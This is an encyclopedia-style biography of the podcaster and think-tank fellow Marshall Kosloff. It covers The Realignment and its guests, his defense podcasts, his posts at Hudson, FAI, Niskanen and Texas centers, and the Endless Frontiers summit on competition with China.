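# Marshall Kosloff: career, podcasts and public views

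## Early career and the launch of The Realignment at Hudson Institute

Marshall Kosloff is an American think-tank fellow who hosts The Realignment, an interview podcast about how American politics has changed since Donald Trump was elected in 2016. He started the show in 2019 with the journalist Saagar Enjeti, when both were fellows at Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, DC. Episode 679 came out in April 2026, according to Podfriend's *The Realignment* listing. Kosloff is also Director of Special Projects at the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank. Its *Marshall Kosloff* page lists two other podcasts, Arsenal of Democracy and Horns of the Dilemma, which cover foreign policy and defense.

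### Education and first jobs

Most public accounts of Kosloff's early career are short and come from organizations that taught or employed him. The fullest is a profile and interview from the Hertog Foundation, which runs courses on politics and political thought in Washington. Kosloff earned a bachelor's degree in political science from the University of Oregon. As an undergraduate he received the Emerging Leader Award from America's Future Foundation, and Red Alert Politics put him on its "Thirty Under Thirty" list for 2015. Red Alert Politics was a site for younger readers that published an annual list of influential conservatives under 30, according to the Washington Journalism and Media Conference's *Ron Meyer* page. The Hertog profile also lists National Review, the conservative magazine, as a past workplace but gives no job title. Kosloff told the foundation that he first heard of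 its courses while working at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a center-right think tank.

In 2016 Kosloff became a Public Interest Fellow. The two-year program for recent graduates and young professionals combines a job in public policy with part-time study. It began in 2015 and draws on the legacy of The Public Interest, the policy journal that Daniel Bell and Irving Kristol founded, according to the Hertog Foundation's *The Public Interest Fellowship* page. Ogar (2026), in *Public Interest Fellowship Program 2026 (Funding available)*, writes that fellows work full time for organizations devoted to American constitutional government. The Public Interest Fellowship advertises evening seminars twice a month, academic retreats and monthly dinners with prominent public figures.

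Kosloff took two Hertog courses in the same period. Yuval Levin, a conservative policy scholar, led the first, on American democratic capitalism, in the summer of 2016. Paul Wolfowitz and Lewis Libby taught the second, on the decisions behind the Iraq War, in the winter of 2017. Both had held senior posts in the administration that started the war. Trump had attacked the war during his campaign, so Kosloff was learning from the Republican establishment just as it lost control of the party. When the foundation asked where he saw himself in ten years, he said he wanted to carry big policy ideas to a more grassroots level and make them useful to people outside Washington.

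Years later, after his politics had moved, Kosloff discussed this training in WelcomeStack's *The Depolarizers*, an interview series about the political center. He said that conservative donors pay young people to read Tocqueville and debate ideas because the donors see universities as serving the left. He added that left-of-center listeners had written to ask why nothing similar existed for them. Such funding explains how a graduate from Oregon could find a paid route into Washington's conservative institutions.

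Kosloff's last job before Hudson was as a researcher on Firing Line with Margaret Hoover, the PBS interview program that revived the title of William F. Buckley's long-running debate show.

### Political realignment and the New Right

A political realignment is a lasting shift of voters and ideas between parties. A single election defeat is not a realignment, because voters may return to their old parties at the next election. According to WelcomeStack's introduction to the Kosloff interview, realignments happen about once a generation, and the most recent party system dates from around 1980, after white Southerners began leaving the Democrats.

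Kosloff, who credits the idea to the Republican pollster Patrick Ruffini, says that race now predicts a person's vote less well than it once did, while class and education predict it better. To guess how a young man in Texas will vote, he said, it is more useful to know whether the man has a college degree than whether he is Latino or Black. He noted that Republicans did not see politics this way in 2013.

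The New Right consists of nationalist and populist conservatives who rose with Trump and reject much of the older free-market Republican program. The difference is clearest on trade. The older program favored low tariffs and left investment to private firms. ChinaTalk's *Vance on China Econ and AI*, written when J.D. Vance was a senator, treats the generous use of tariffs as a departure from the party's usual free-market economics. Some members prefer the name "national conservatism", and The Realignment's first episode came from a conference of that name.

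### The launch in 2019

The show's feed began with a trailer, "Welcome to The Realignment", on July 29, 2019. Podm8 dates the Vance interview August 5 and one with the columnist George Will August 13. Hudson dates the Vance episode August 6.

*The Realignment* started in 2019, not 2020 as some podcast directories say. Hudson Institute announced the launch with Vance as the guest of episode 1 and Will due in episode 2, and its transcript of the Vance episode is dated 2019. Apple Podcasts also lists the show as active from 2019.

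Hudson promised a weekly program on shifting norms in national security, economics, technology and the role of government. It named three events that had upset conventional wisdom: Trump's unexpected election, populist revolts in Europe, and the arrival of an "aggressive and unapologetic China". "Realignment" usually means voters moving between parties, but Hudson used it from the beginning to cover foreign policy and technology as well as elections. Kosloff's later projects grew out of those subjects.

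Enjeti was the better-known host. He already co-hosted Rising, Hill TV's political talk show, and had been chief White House correspondent for The Daily Caller, a conservative news site, according to Hidden Forces' *Is America Undergoing a Narrative Reset or a Realignment?*. He interviewed Trump while at The Daily Caller. Kosloff had previously worked behind the camera.

Both men held the title of media fellow, a think-tank post for someone who makes journalism or podcasts and does not do policy research. The post gives the fellow an institutional home and a name that helps in booking guests, while the think tank can promote the interviews as its own and reach people who don't usually read policy papers. When Secretary of State Mike Pompeo came on the show, Hudson emailed its mailing list under the heading *Hudson's The Realignment Podcast Discusses U.S. Foreign Policy*, quoting Pompeo on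 the administration's record. Kosloff closed the first episode by sending listeners to Hudson's website.

The theme also suited Hudson, which Herman Kahn and Max Singer founded in 1961. In the institute's *2019 Annual Report*, its leaders called its work essential in a "current period of profound policy realignment."

### The first episode: J.D. Vance

The hosts interviewed Vance in 2019 at the national conservatism conference in Washington, where he had just given a talk. Kosloff and Enjeti's *Transcript* (2019) records the conversation. Vance had not yet run for office. He had written Hillbilly Elegy, a memoir of a poor childhood in the Rust Belt, and was managing partner of Rise of the Rest, a venture capital fund for the American heartland. He became vice president in 2025.

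Kosloff began by asking Vance what the "realignment world" was, since people understood "realignment" differently. Vance said that, politically, Republican voters had become more working-class and more distant from the largest companies, while many Republican politicians had grown up in a different kind of Republican Party. Ideologically, he said, conservatives had to decide what to do for those voters within their own principles. He thought the party was still far from having a governing coalition that could turn the new mood into policy. He called Trump the catalyst but said the gap between Republican voters and their politicians predated 2016.

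Vance said that the United States should regard China as it should have regarded Nazi Germany in the mid-1930s, and that China was the more dangerous of the two because it was larger and more ambitious. Hudson used this passage in its launch announcement. Vance's two economic complaints were that China used industrial policy, meaning state support for chosen industries, to pull whole supply chains out of the United States, and that it stole intellectual property. Kosloff followed up by asking which supply chains Vance meant, without addressing the comparison to Nazi Germany. Vance named the iPhone's supply chain.

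Kosloff then asked when the relationship had gone wrong, suggesting China's entry into global trade in 2001, the end of the Cold War or the Tiananmen Square massacre. Vance thought letting China into the World Trade Organization had probably been a bad idea, but he declined to blame any single decision. He thought American policymakers had accepted the loss of jobs in return for cheaper goods. Enjeti raised the main objection to Trump's tariffs, that they hurt the farmers and white working-class voters who had supported him. Vance replied that most farmers were taking a longer view, though his only evidence was that the journalist Salena Zito had told him so an hour or two earlier.

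The conference had voted in favor of industrial policy, and Kosloff said this would have looked strange five years earlier, when conservatives argued that government should not pick winners and losers. He brought up Solyndra, a solar company that went bankrupt after receiving a federal loan guarantee. Vance, who had spoken for the resolution, said he did not want officials choosing individual investments, but government could set broad goals and favor work that served them. He gave the example of neuroscientists, who could earn more by making apps attractive than by working on Alzheimer's disease. Public research money, he said, could make the Alzheimer's work a better job.

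Enjeti asked Vance how he would answer guests who trusted the market. Vance agreed with the economist Friedrich Hayek that prices are a very good way to direct resources, but argued that the United States already had an industrial policy and would not admit it. He cited Section 230, the law that shields internet platforms from most liability for what their users post. The example shows that legal rules favor some businesses over others, but not that officials can deliberately choose better rules, which a follower of Hayek would dispute.

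Vance's criticism of technology companies came partly from his time working for the investor Peter Thiel. He argued that the country had plenty of new software but too little progress in energy, transportation and materials. He connected this to China, arguing that theft of intellectual property pushes investors toward software, because a drug company depends on patents that others can copy, while Facebook and Google are hard to displace when so many people already use them. When Kosloff asked about bias against conservatives on the platforms, Vance said the evidence he had seen pointed to it, though he named no study and referred to what employees said off the record. He thought even a two-percent shift in votes would matter. He treated harmful content as a separate problem and was ready to use political power to address it.

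During the interview, Kosloff observed that nobody had mentioned the individual, whom Hayek and Milton Friedman had made central to twentieth-century conservatism. He asked what a single person was supposed to do against such large forces. He was testing the new conservatism against the principles of the old, without arguing for either. Vance answered by talking about his grandmother, who took him in despite her own hard life. He said that personal choices deserved praise, but that people make good choices more easily where there are good jobs.

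### Guests of the first two seasons

Will, the guest on episode 2, belonged to the older school. Hudson billed the episode as a discussion of government regulation of technology, the threat from China, and whether the United States should respond to that threat with a national economic strategy built on manufacturing. The first two guests, a champion of the realignment and a critic of it, therefore faced much the same questions.

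The show's range soon widened. In episode 3, the hosts discussed the populist backlash against Silicon Valley with Matt Stoller, an opponent of corporate monopoly, and Zach Graves, head of policy at the technology-policy group Lincoln Network. On September 24, 2019, they debated socialism with Bhaskar Sunkara, the founding editor of the left-wing magazine Jacobin. Hudson Institute later re-released that episode as *The Realignment Ep. 37 Re-Up*. The hosts also went to Capitol Hill to interview Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, one of two senators who Vance had said were reckoning with the realignment. The interview first aired on October 29, 2019. Enjeti and Kosloff repeated it the next year as *The Realignment Ep. 36 Re-Up*, citing events in Hong Kong and disputes over speech on the large platforms.

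Krystal Ball, Enjeti's co-host on Rising, appeared in the second season. In Enjeti and Kosloff's *The Realignment Ep. 24*, she argued for the populist left, and Enjeti, also appearing as a guest, argued for the populist right. In *The Realignment Ep. 27*, Jane Coaston, then a senior politics reporter at Vox, discussed the state of the conservative movement.

In a post for Lincoln Network (2020), which had just agreed to work with the podcast, Kosloff wrote that the two seasons had more than 40 episodes. The show hosted opponents of the New Right, but the officeholders he listed as guests (Pompeo, Hawley, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Mike Gallagher) were all Republicans. Ball and Sunkara, the guests he listed from the left, worked in the media.

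The second season had opened before a live audience at Hudson's offices on Pennsylvania Avenue on January 21, 2020. Vance returned, this time with Michael Lind, who had just published The New Class War. In *Michael Lind on Reviving Democracy*, Lind told Sibarium that his subject was a conflict between the university-educated managers and professionals who dominate Western democracies and a working class of all races with a high school education. According to Hudson's notice for the event, which Democracy Digest carried, Lind's remedy was to bring working-class majorities into decisions in politics, the economy and culture; the alternative was endless clashes between globalists and populists.

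Lind did not fit easily in either party. In *The Return of Class Conflict*, Hammond (2020) recalled that Lind had broken with the Republicans in 1992 over their tolerance of Pat Buchanan, the nationalist presidential candidate, and had then warned for decades that deregulation, free trade and open immigration would provoke a populist revolt. By 2020, readers took his views for a more intelligent version of Trumpism. Lind drew his dividing line at the college degree, as Kosloff later did with the young man in Texas.

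## The Lincoln Network years: technology, AI and the role of main host

On July 29, 2020, a year after The Realignment launched at Hudson, Kosloff announced that the podcast would also work with Lincoln Network, a technology-policy think tank that held an annual conference called Reboot. In his post for Lincoln Network, he wrote that he first met its head of policy, Zach Graves, by interviewing him and Matt Stoller for the show's third episode.

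Kosloff's favorite episodes of the first two seasons were those about Silicon Valley's good and bad effects on American society. Besides the one with Graves and Stoller, he listed interviews with Rachel Bovard of the Internet Accountability Project, the New York Times reporter Mike Isaac, and Klon Kitchen, who directed the Heritage Foundation's technology policy center. Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, was the last guest of the second season. Kosloff planned to spend more of the third season on technology policy and on relations between Silicon Valley and Washington.

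He also planned to increase the schedule to two episodes a week from August 4. Senator Marco Rubio was the season's first guest, on the day of the announcement. The next two were the investors Balaji Srinivasan and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir and a partner at the venture capital firm 8VC. Srinivasan discussed the decentralization of the media and the technology industry's quarrel with the reporters who cover it.

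Kosloff called the arrangement a "collaboration" and mentioned no sum of money. The episode notes that My Podcast Data collects in *Explorez tous les épisodes de The Realignment* show some of what it involved. In October 2020 the show released "sponsored bonus episodes" to preview that year's Reboot conference. In one, Reeves Wiedeman discussed his book on Adam Neumann, the founder of WeWork. The show recorded an interview at Reboot in Miami in 2022, and listeners received discounts on conference tickets in 2022 and 2024.

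Lincoln Network became the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) in the spring of 2023. The notes for the May 12 episode link to the announcement of the change, but those for April 13 do not. Episode notes still included the link in August 2024 but no longer did by October. FAI was still involved in March 2025, when Kosloff opened a series on Texas politics by interviewing George P. Bush, a former state land commissioner. The podcast directory Play Podcasts lists the interview as an "FAI Presents" episode.

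FAI also made Kosloff a media fellow. Its biography of him lists the same title at Hudson, so he held posts at both think tanks. Meanwhile, the podcast built up its own income from listeners.

### Technology episodes

The show gave a good deal of time to technology investors. According to Play Podcasts, guests in the summer of 2022 included Marc Andreessen, who helped create the Mosaic web browser and later co-founded the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. He discussed falling trust in institutions and answered skeptics of Web3, a plan to rebuild internet services around cryptocurrency technology. Two days later, Katherine Boyle, a partner at the same firm, presented "American Dynamism", the name of her investment practice, as a response to technological and social stagnation.

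Srinivasan returned that July with the more radical idea that "network states", which begin as online communities, would succeed the nation-state. He also thought politics would reorganize around cryptocurrencies during the 2020s. Later that month, Matthew Ball made the case for the metaverse, a proposed successor to today's internet. By the following February, the hosts were discussing where crypto would go after its crash.

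Critics of the industry also came on, most of them journalists with new books. Alec MacGillis of ProPublica discussed Amazon in March 2021. In July, Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang of The New York Times talked about Facebook and whether antitrust action would address the complaints against technology companies. In September, Max Chafkin, who had written a book on Peter Thiel, discussed the Silicon Valley right. In May 2023, Rohit Chopra, then director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, argued for aggressive enforcement of existing laws and described the unusual alliances that anti-monopoly policy can create.

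In March 2023, after Congress held hearings on the Chinese-owned app TikTok, Kosloff's guest was Adam Kovacevich, head of the Chamber of Progress, a center-left technology group. According to Play Podcasts, they discussed the arguments for and against banning TikTok or forcing its sale. They also discussed a precedent in which the federal committee that reviews foreign investment ordered the owner of the dating app Grindr to sell it.

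In a December 2022 review reproduced by Chartable, a podcast-statistics site, one listener complained that guests met "little to no push back". A single review is weak evidence, but it fits Kosloff's 2019 interview with Vance, in which he asked for details but did not challenge the comparison of China to Nazi Germany. His method suits listeners who want to hear a guest's argument in full better than those who want to hear it tested against objections.

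In the first episode, Vance had complained about slow progress outside software, and from 2022 the show spent more time on physical industry. At Reboot in October 2022, investors Jai Malik and Lucas Bagno discussed much the same problem, trying to separate the industrial challenges that start-ups and venture capital could solve from those that needed policy changes.

Two episodes on energy followed in early 2023. Charles Seife, a historian of fusion research, helped Kosloff distinguish promise from hype after the Department of Energy announced a successful fusion reaction. Bret Kugelmass, the founder of the nuclear company Last Energy, explained how he hoped to build cheaper reactors. In August 2025 the economics writer Noah Smith and Sam D'Amico, who runs the appliance start-up Impulse Labs, discussed what they called the "electric tech stack" of batteries, motors, power electronics and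 computing. According to Podfriend, another directory, they argued that China had taken the lead in electrification and that the United States needed a serious industrial policy to respond. Kosloff's later work on the abundance agenda returned to many of these questions about what the country can build.

Kosloff also discussed technology on other people's programs. In September 2021 he was the guest on episode #301 of Tech Policy Podcast, which the think tank TechFreedom produces. The episode covered how American politics, media and culture were changing, and whether institutions such as Big Tech and the Republican Party were managing to adapt. Its notes recommended his second show, The Deep End, which he hosted for On Deck, a community for people in start-ups, a field he was also covering on The Realignment.

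In February 2025 Kosloff interviewed Jon Askonas, a senior fellow at FAI, about the "tech right" and its place in Trump's new coalition. They talked about what Silicon Valley's rightward turn meant for the conservative movement and about a new technology agenda for the right, centered on the family.

### From two hosts to one

In his 2020 post, Kosloff still described the podcast as joint work with Enjeti. On June 1, 2021, The Realignment carried the news that Enjeti and Krystal Ball were leaving Rising to start their own program, Breaking Points. The new show probably left Enjeti less time for interviews, though neither he nor Kosloff is known to have cited this as a reason for what followed.

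By the spring of 2022 Kosloff was doing some interviews alone, including one with the political scientist Yascha Mounk. Enjeti joined him for others, such as one with Matthew Continetti about the history of the American right. The two also discussed the news without a guest in four episodes between May 31 and July 1. That December, a second reviewer on Chartable wrote that Enjeti's role had shrunk substantially.

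Kosloff again appeared alone on April 4, 2023, to announce a change of purpose for the show in a 17-minute episode called "Introducing The Realignment Part II". After more than 350 episodes, he thought the show had to go beyond describing realignments and begin to set out what ought to be done.

The joint episodes continued for at least another year and a half. On Election Day 2024 the hosts discussed where their idea of a realignment had been right and wrong, and on November 10 they answered listeners' questions about Trump's second victory. By then Kosloff was also recording a monthly conversation with Steve Teles, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University and the Niskanen Center.

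In January 2025 the notes described Enjeti as the co-host of Breaking Points who "joins The Realignment", the same wording they use for guests. That June he "returns" to discuss the airstrikes on Iran, but he had just come back from paternity leave, so the word is weak evidence that he was now a guest. In March 2026, however, the notes again described him as returning, and as co-host of Breaking Points, to discuss what war with Iran meant for the New Right.

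Some official descriptions of the show are out of date. The show's general summary on Podfriend still names both Kosloff and Enjeti. The Niskanen Center, the podcast's home since September 2025, uses the same summary without Enjeti's name and lists Kosloff as the only host. Kosloff's biography at Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, still calls him "co-host", although it places him at Niskanen. In practice, Kosloff has been the main host since January 2025 at the latest, and he did much of the interviewing well before that.

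### Output, newsletter and subscription

The show was busiest in 2022, when it released 151 episodes, or almost three a week. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Kosloff and Enjeti began daily coverage of the war, which accounts for part of the total. Play Podcasts lists an interview on nuclear weapons from March 30 as day 20 of the series. Another daily series, on the themes of the year, ran in the first half of December. Short previews of episodes for paying subscribers added to the count.

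By spring 2026 the Play Podcasts catalogue held 602 episodes, with about 560 hours of audio and a median length of 58 minutes. It starts in 2020, so it omits the first year. The feed's own episode numbers are higher because they include previews and listener questions. The main episodes are numbered separately in their titles, and that count reached 601 in April 2026. By then the show had slowed to about one episode a week.

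In January 2023 the hosts held a conference in Washington, The Realignment Live, and released the sessions in three parts. Stoller and Julius Krein, the editor of the journal American Affairs, discussed whether the realignment was real. In another session Danny O'Brien of the Filecoin Foundation argued for "radical decentralization".

A weekly newsletter began on Substack on November 27, 2020. The newsletter directory Reletter lists Kosloff as the author, with 120 issues and both free and paid versions. He used it for reading lists, listener questions and short commentary, including an issue on the anti-monopoly movement and another on how to think about China. The latest issue Reletter lists is from about 2023, but episode notes still linked to the newsletter in June 2026.

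Early in 2022 the show asked listeners for tips. By April it had replaced these with a paid subscription through Supercast, a service that sells access to extra podcast episodes. Subscribers could send in questions and hear the hosts answer them, while everyone else got a preview, often only a few minutes long. The hosts made the first question session, in June, free to all after they fell behind on that week's discussion episode. From May to early July the show notes thanked subscribers for making the show's "expanded coverage" possible.

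The subscription depended heavily on the two hosts appearing together, since their conversations were its main attraction. Advertisements for it stopped appearing in the notes after December 2024, a month after the joint session on Trump's victory. The timing suggests that the paid service declined along with the partnership, though Kosloff may also have needed it less because think tanks were supporting him.

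### Interviews about AI

Kosloff has interviewed guests about artificial intelligence since early 2023, but there is no record of his own view of its risks or of any proposal by him for regulating the companies that develop it. The published summaries of the interviews give the topics and the guests' arguments, but not his questions or replies.

The hosts took a subscriber's question about ChatGPT in January 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI released it. In February they discussed the chatbot and the rise of AI with Aarthi Ramamurthy and Sriram Krishnan, two investors who hosted the technology program The Good Time Show. They also discussed crypto, social media and the guests' complaints about mainstream press coverage of technology.

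Paul Scharre, who wrote Four Battlegrounds, came on the show in March 2023 to discuss AI and national power, including what the competition meant for national security and how the United States, Europe and China each planned to dominate the field. The episode fit the show's long-running focus on China, which Hudson had named as a theme at the launch. Kosloff also did an interview about robots and AI in warfare in January 2026.

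In May 2023, on episode 370 of The Realignment, Kosloff spoke about work with Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Lee argued that recent advances in AI did not point to mass unemployment. He began with Andreessen's 2011 prediction that software would "eat" the world. Lee thought the 2010s had shown the limits of this prediction, because software changed the physical economy much less than its promoters expected. He expected AI to follow a similar path, since work that depends on people would be very hard for robots to do.

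Lee's comparison is most persuasive for jobs that need hands or a human presence. It is less reassuring for people who work entirely on a screen, because AI can compete with them without a robot. Kosloff and Lee also discussed what an AI revolution without mass unemployment might look like.

In the later interviews, AI usually came up as part of another argument. In March 2025, George P. Bush said he was interested in how AI affects elections. That May, John Cassidy of The New Yorker, who had written a history of capitalism's critics, discussed the disruption he expected from AI alongside the failures of trade policy. In January 2026, Brink Lindsey, a senior vice president at Niskanen, explained how he had stopped being a "professional libertarian". He and Kosloff also discussed the challenges and opportunities AI would bring.

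In a May 2026 interview, Representative Josh Harder explained the Build America Caucus, a bipartisan group in Congress that wants to remove obstacles to construction. He and Kosloff debated the electricity that AI will need, along with housing, education and foreign aid. The caucus is concerned with permits and infrastructure, and the growth of AI adds to what the country has to build.

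## National security podcasts and the Endless Frontiers summit

In August 2023, four years after the launch of The Realignment, Hudson Institute gave Kosloff a weekly podcast on foreign policy and defense, which he hosted without Enjeti. By April 2025 he had also held posts at an investment fund and two University of Texas research centers, and had helped found Endless Frontiers, a private summit in Austin on American strength and competition with China.

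### Arsenal of Democracy

Hudson named the podcast Arsenal of Democracy, a phrase President Franklin Roosevelt used in December 1940, when he wanted American factories to arm Britain against Nazi Germany. According to MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Arsenal of Democracy*, the show began with a trailer on August 9, 2023, and ran for 48 numbered episodes, the last on December 4, 2024.

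Hudson Institute's *Introducing Arsenal of Democracy* described perhaps the most dangerous geopolitical landscape since the height of the Cold War and presented the show as a way to help US policymakers meet the threats. All the guests in the first 13 episodes came from Hudson. The first, Walter Russell Mead, discussed what it would take at home to build an arsenal of democracy for this century. Kosloff also released that interview to his existing audience on The Realignment, in *Podcast Premiere*.

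From December 2023, Kosloff more often invited guests who make or finance military technology. About a dozen of the later episodes featured executives or investors from companies such as Palantir, the drone maker Shield AI and the rocket company United Launch Alliance. They knew the Pentagon's purchasing system from experience, but many also stood to profit from the changes they recommended. In April 2024, Brandon Tseng, the president of Shield AI, argued that the country had the technology it needed but not the money or the means to produce weapons in bulk. Hudson's episode notes cited Tseng's own company as a "perfect example" of that technology.

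In a July 10, 2024, episode of the podcast, Hudson senior fellow Michael Doran discussed whether the United States should build a small, technologically advanced army or produce shells, artillery and tanks in overwhelming numbers. Citing Ukraine and Gaza, he argued that modern wars are still slow and large and use a lot of materiel. In March, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, had instead emphasized software, saying that America's lead in it should drive a revival of the country's manufacturing.

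Raj Shah, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, spoke two weeks after Doran about the problem of using $3 million missiles to shoot down $15,000 drones. At those prices, the defender spends 200 times as much as the attacker. This supports Doran's case for quantity, although an army may need new technology to make cheap interceptors.

Guests also differed over how a rivalry with China should end. In June 2024, the security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch explained why the United States had to win a cold war with China and how to keep it "cold". In September, Matthew Kroenig and Dan Negrea called for "complete and total victory" by combining Ronald Reagan's foreign policy with Trump's. No guest in the 48 episode descriptions argues for a smaller American role in the world, though that argument did appear on The Realignment.

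### Horns of a Dilemma and the university posts

By March 2024 Kosloff was the National Security Media and Journalism Fellow at the University of Texas at Austin's Clements Center for National Security. The center's undated biography of him mentions one duty, hosting the podcast Horns of a Dilemma, which the center makes with War on the Rocks, an online publication about defense and foreign policy. Texas National Security Review's *Horns of a Dilemma* describes the show as the main podcast of an academic journal and says it combines interviews with lectures and panels.

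On March 23, 2024, the Clements Center released a discussion that Kosloff moderated between Jeff Decker of Stanford University and Noah Sheinbaum, the founder of Frontdoor Defense. They had written an article on problems in the Defense Department's industrial base, the companies and factories that supply the military. In another episode, which Winamp lists on August 30, Kosloff and the political scientist Jim Goldgeier discussed NATO's expansion and the future of the US role in Europe. The April 5 episode had no studio host and is listed by Play Podcasts as a campus book talk about American soldiers in Iraq.

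*Horns of a Dilemma* continued without him. In 2026, Podfriend listed Sheena Chestnut Greitens, Ryan Vest and Francis J. Gavin as its hosts. The Niskanen Center page that lists Kosloff as host of both defense podcasts is therefore out of date, and it gives the title incorrectly as "Horns of the Dilemma".

Kosloff's other university post was at the Robert Strauss Center for International Security and Law, also in Austin. The center lists him as a senior fellow in its Technology, Security, and Global Affairs Program but doesn't give his duties or dates. Its biography of him describes Arsenal of Democracy as a current show, which suggests the biography was written in 2023 or 2024.

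### America's Frontier Fund

The Strauss Center and Niskanen biographies both call Kosloff an entrepreneur-in-residence at America's Frontier Fund. Investment firms usually give that title to someone developing a new venture in a temporary post. Kosloff's venture was probably the Austin summit, since the fund sponsored it and one of the fund's founders co-chaired it with him. Niskanen's page still calls the summit "upcoming", so the text probably dates from before April 2025, and the fund may no longer employ him.

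America's Frontier Fund started in 2021 and invests in what it calls frontier technology. Fortune (2024) described it as the venture capital arm of a nonprofit whose donors include Mark Cuban, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Peter Thiel. The White House supported the fund at its launch, according to CyberScoop's *White House backed fund promises to accelerate 'deep tech' advancements in cybersecurity*. Gilman Louie, then its chief executive, wanted the United States to do more to win a competition with China in artificial intelligence, quantum computing, fusion, microelectronics and synthetic biology. Such technologies take years of laboratory work before they earn money, so ordinary venture investors often prefer software.

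The fund tries to close that gap by buying stakes in companies and by creating new ones through Roadrunner Venture Studios. Roadrunner began in New Mexico and helps scientists from national, university and corporate laboratories find money and staff. America's Frontier Fund says in its press material that it also leads an investors' network for the Quad, the partnership of the United States, Japan, India and Australia.

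Fortune (2026) reports that America's Frontier Fund was on a list of 17 funds that joined a Pentagon program in early 2025. The program commits capital to private funds that invest in technologies the Pentagon considers critical.

Kosloff's work for the fund overlapped with his journalism. He interviewed Adam Hammer, Roadrunner's chief executive, on Arsenal of Democracy in August 2024 and again for the Endless Frontiers podcast in April 2025. The notes for the first interview, in Hudson Institute's *An Innovative Arsenal of Democracy Benefits More than Just Defense*, do not mention the fund. Kosloff may not have joined it by then, but by the second interview he was producing a summit it sponsored.

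### Endless Frontiers

Kosloff founded Endless Frontiers in 2024 with co-chairs Jordan Blashek, Rush Doshi and Evan Loomis. Blashek, a former Marine officer, had co-founded America's Frontier Fund. Doshi runs the China Strategy Initiative at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank. The council hosts the summit with four Texas universities: the University of Texas at Austin, Texas A&M, Baylor and Rice.

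The first summit took place in Austin in April 2025. More than 200 people attended by invitation, including officials from the Trump, Biden, Obama and Bush administrations, members of Congress, scientists and investors, according to Axios' *The future of U.S. security is today taking shape in Texas* (2025). Blashek told Axios that parts of America's ecosystem "just never talk to each other". The sponsors included his fund and two venture capital firms that invest in defense, Overmatch Ventures and Joe Lonsdale's 8VC.

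The name refers to *Science, the Endless Frontier*, a 1945 report by the presidential science adviser Vannevar Bush. *Unleashing American Innovation*, by Doshi and the council's president, Michael Froman, traces the connection to Bush's argument that neither government nor business could produce major scientific advances alone. Froman thought the partnership between the two had since weakened, because private research had grown but served mainly commercial ends. Doshi wanted the government to adopt new technology faster and tell companies more clearly what it needed. He reasoned that investors will fund work that serves the national interest if they can expect large, long-term government purchases. This argument also suits the funds that sponsored the event, since they own companies that would sell to the government.

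Over three days the participants worked in 20 groups on five priorities: defense production, industrial capacity, secure infrastructure and supply chains, a more capable government, and national unity. They disagreed about tariffs on allies and cuts to scientific research, both policies of the administration, whose officials were present. Axios had reported beforehand that participants would leave with a "game plan". Afterward Doshi spoke of continuing the work in study groups over the next year, so they probably did not agree on a plan at the summit.

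Most of the summit was off the record. The main public event was a speech on April 14 by Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science and technology adviser. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the Endless Frontiers Retreat* (Kratsios, 2025), he said that America had grown complacent over the last few decades and that renewing the nation would require the "reinvigoration of American science and industry".

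As executive producer, Kosloff supplied much of the rest of the public record through a podcast. PodcastAI's *Endless Frontiers* lists several short interviews under the date of Kratsios's speech. Kathleen Hicks, deputy secretary of defense under Biden, spoke for 22 minutes about speeding up defense innovation. Jennifer Pahlka, a former White House technology official, discussed state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions. Roy Bahat, an investor at Bloomberg Beta, talked about labor and AI.

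Kosloff introduced the project to The Realignment's audience on April 22, 2025, in a 41-minute interview with Doshi. According to Play Podcasts, they discussed Endless Frontiers' goals for the decade, America's advantages and disadvantages relative to China, and how far a debate about national competitiveness should be about China. Froman addressed the same question in his account of the summit, saying that inventors do not wake up every morning thinking about how to respond to Beijing.

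The second summit took place in April 2026, again with about 200 guests. Axios' *Trump and Biden admin officials gather in Austin* (2026) named Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Avril Haines, his director of national intelligence, alongside several Trump appointees. One of the appointees, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, had argued on Arsenal of Democracy in 2023 for action against TikTok. Executives from Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril were also due to attend.

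The theme was "The Return of American Moonshots", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Innovation, Tech, and Policy Leaders Focus on Rebuilding America and Outcompeting China*. AI was now one of the five main subjects, and on-the-record speakers discussed local opposition to new data centers. Janet Petro, director of the Kennedy Space Center, described plans for a moon base.

The council says nearly all the money comes from the hosts and from foundations such as Hewlett and Sloan, with some private support from Overmatch and 8VC. It does not list America's Frontier Fund among the backers. Blashek has since become a general partner at Overmatch, according to Foresight Institute's *Jordan Blashek*.

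### Arguments over China and Pentagon spending

Kosloff's own position on China is harder to establish than that of his guests or employers. In 2023 he published an issue of his newsletter that Reletter lists as "Preserve, Deter, & Accommodate - The Realignment's China Policy". Few guests on Arsenal of Democracy would have put accommodation next to deterrence, but the title doesn't show what he would concede to Beijing or fight to preserve. That he helped found Endless Frontiers is firmer evidence that he thinks competition with China is important enough to build an institution around. That institution treats the work as largely domestic.

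On The Realignment, Kosloff let people with opposed views of China make their cases. A 2022 episode carried two interviews in a row, so each guest could finish his argument without having to answer the other. Aaron Friedberg, a Princeton professor, argued that the policy of engaging with China after the Cold War had failed. Zachary Karabell, a writer on finance and history, then argued for resisting Russia's actual aggression before China's hypothetical aggression.

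Kosloff took a more active part on November 13, 2025, when William Hartung and Ben Freeman came on to criticize military spending. Both work at the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors a more restrained foreign policy, and they had just published *Trillion Dollar War Machine*. According to its subtitle, runaway military spending "drives America into foreign wars" and bankrupts the country. According to Podfriend, the three debated why the Pentagon's budget keeps rising although every president this century has promised to do less abroad and invest more at home. They also debated the influence of money on foreign policy and the proper use of American power.

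In the show's notes, Kosloff and a guest usually just "discuss" a subject, so "debate" suggests that he pushed back, though the notes don't include his objections. He gave the critics more than an hour. The booking itself is significant because their complaint about money applied to people he worked with. Defense investors had helped pay for a summit he had produced.

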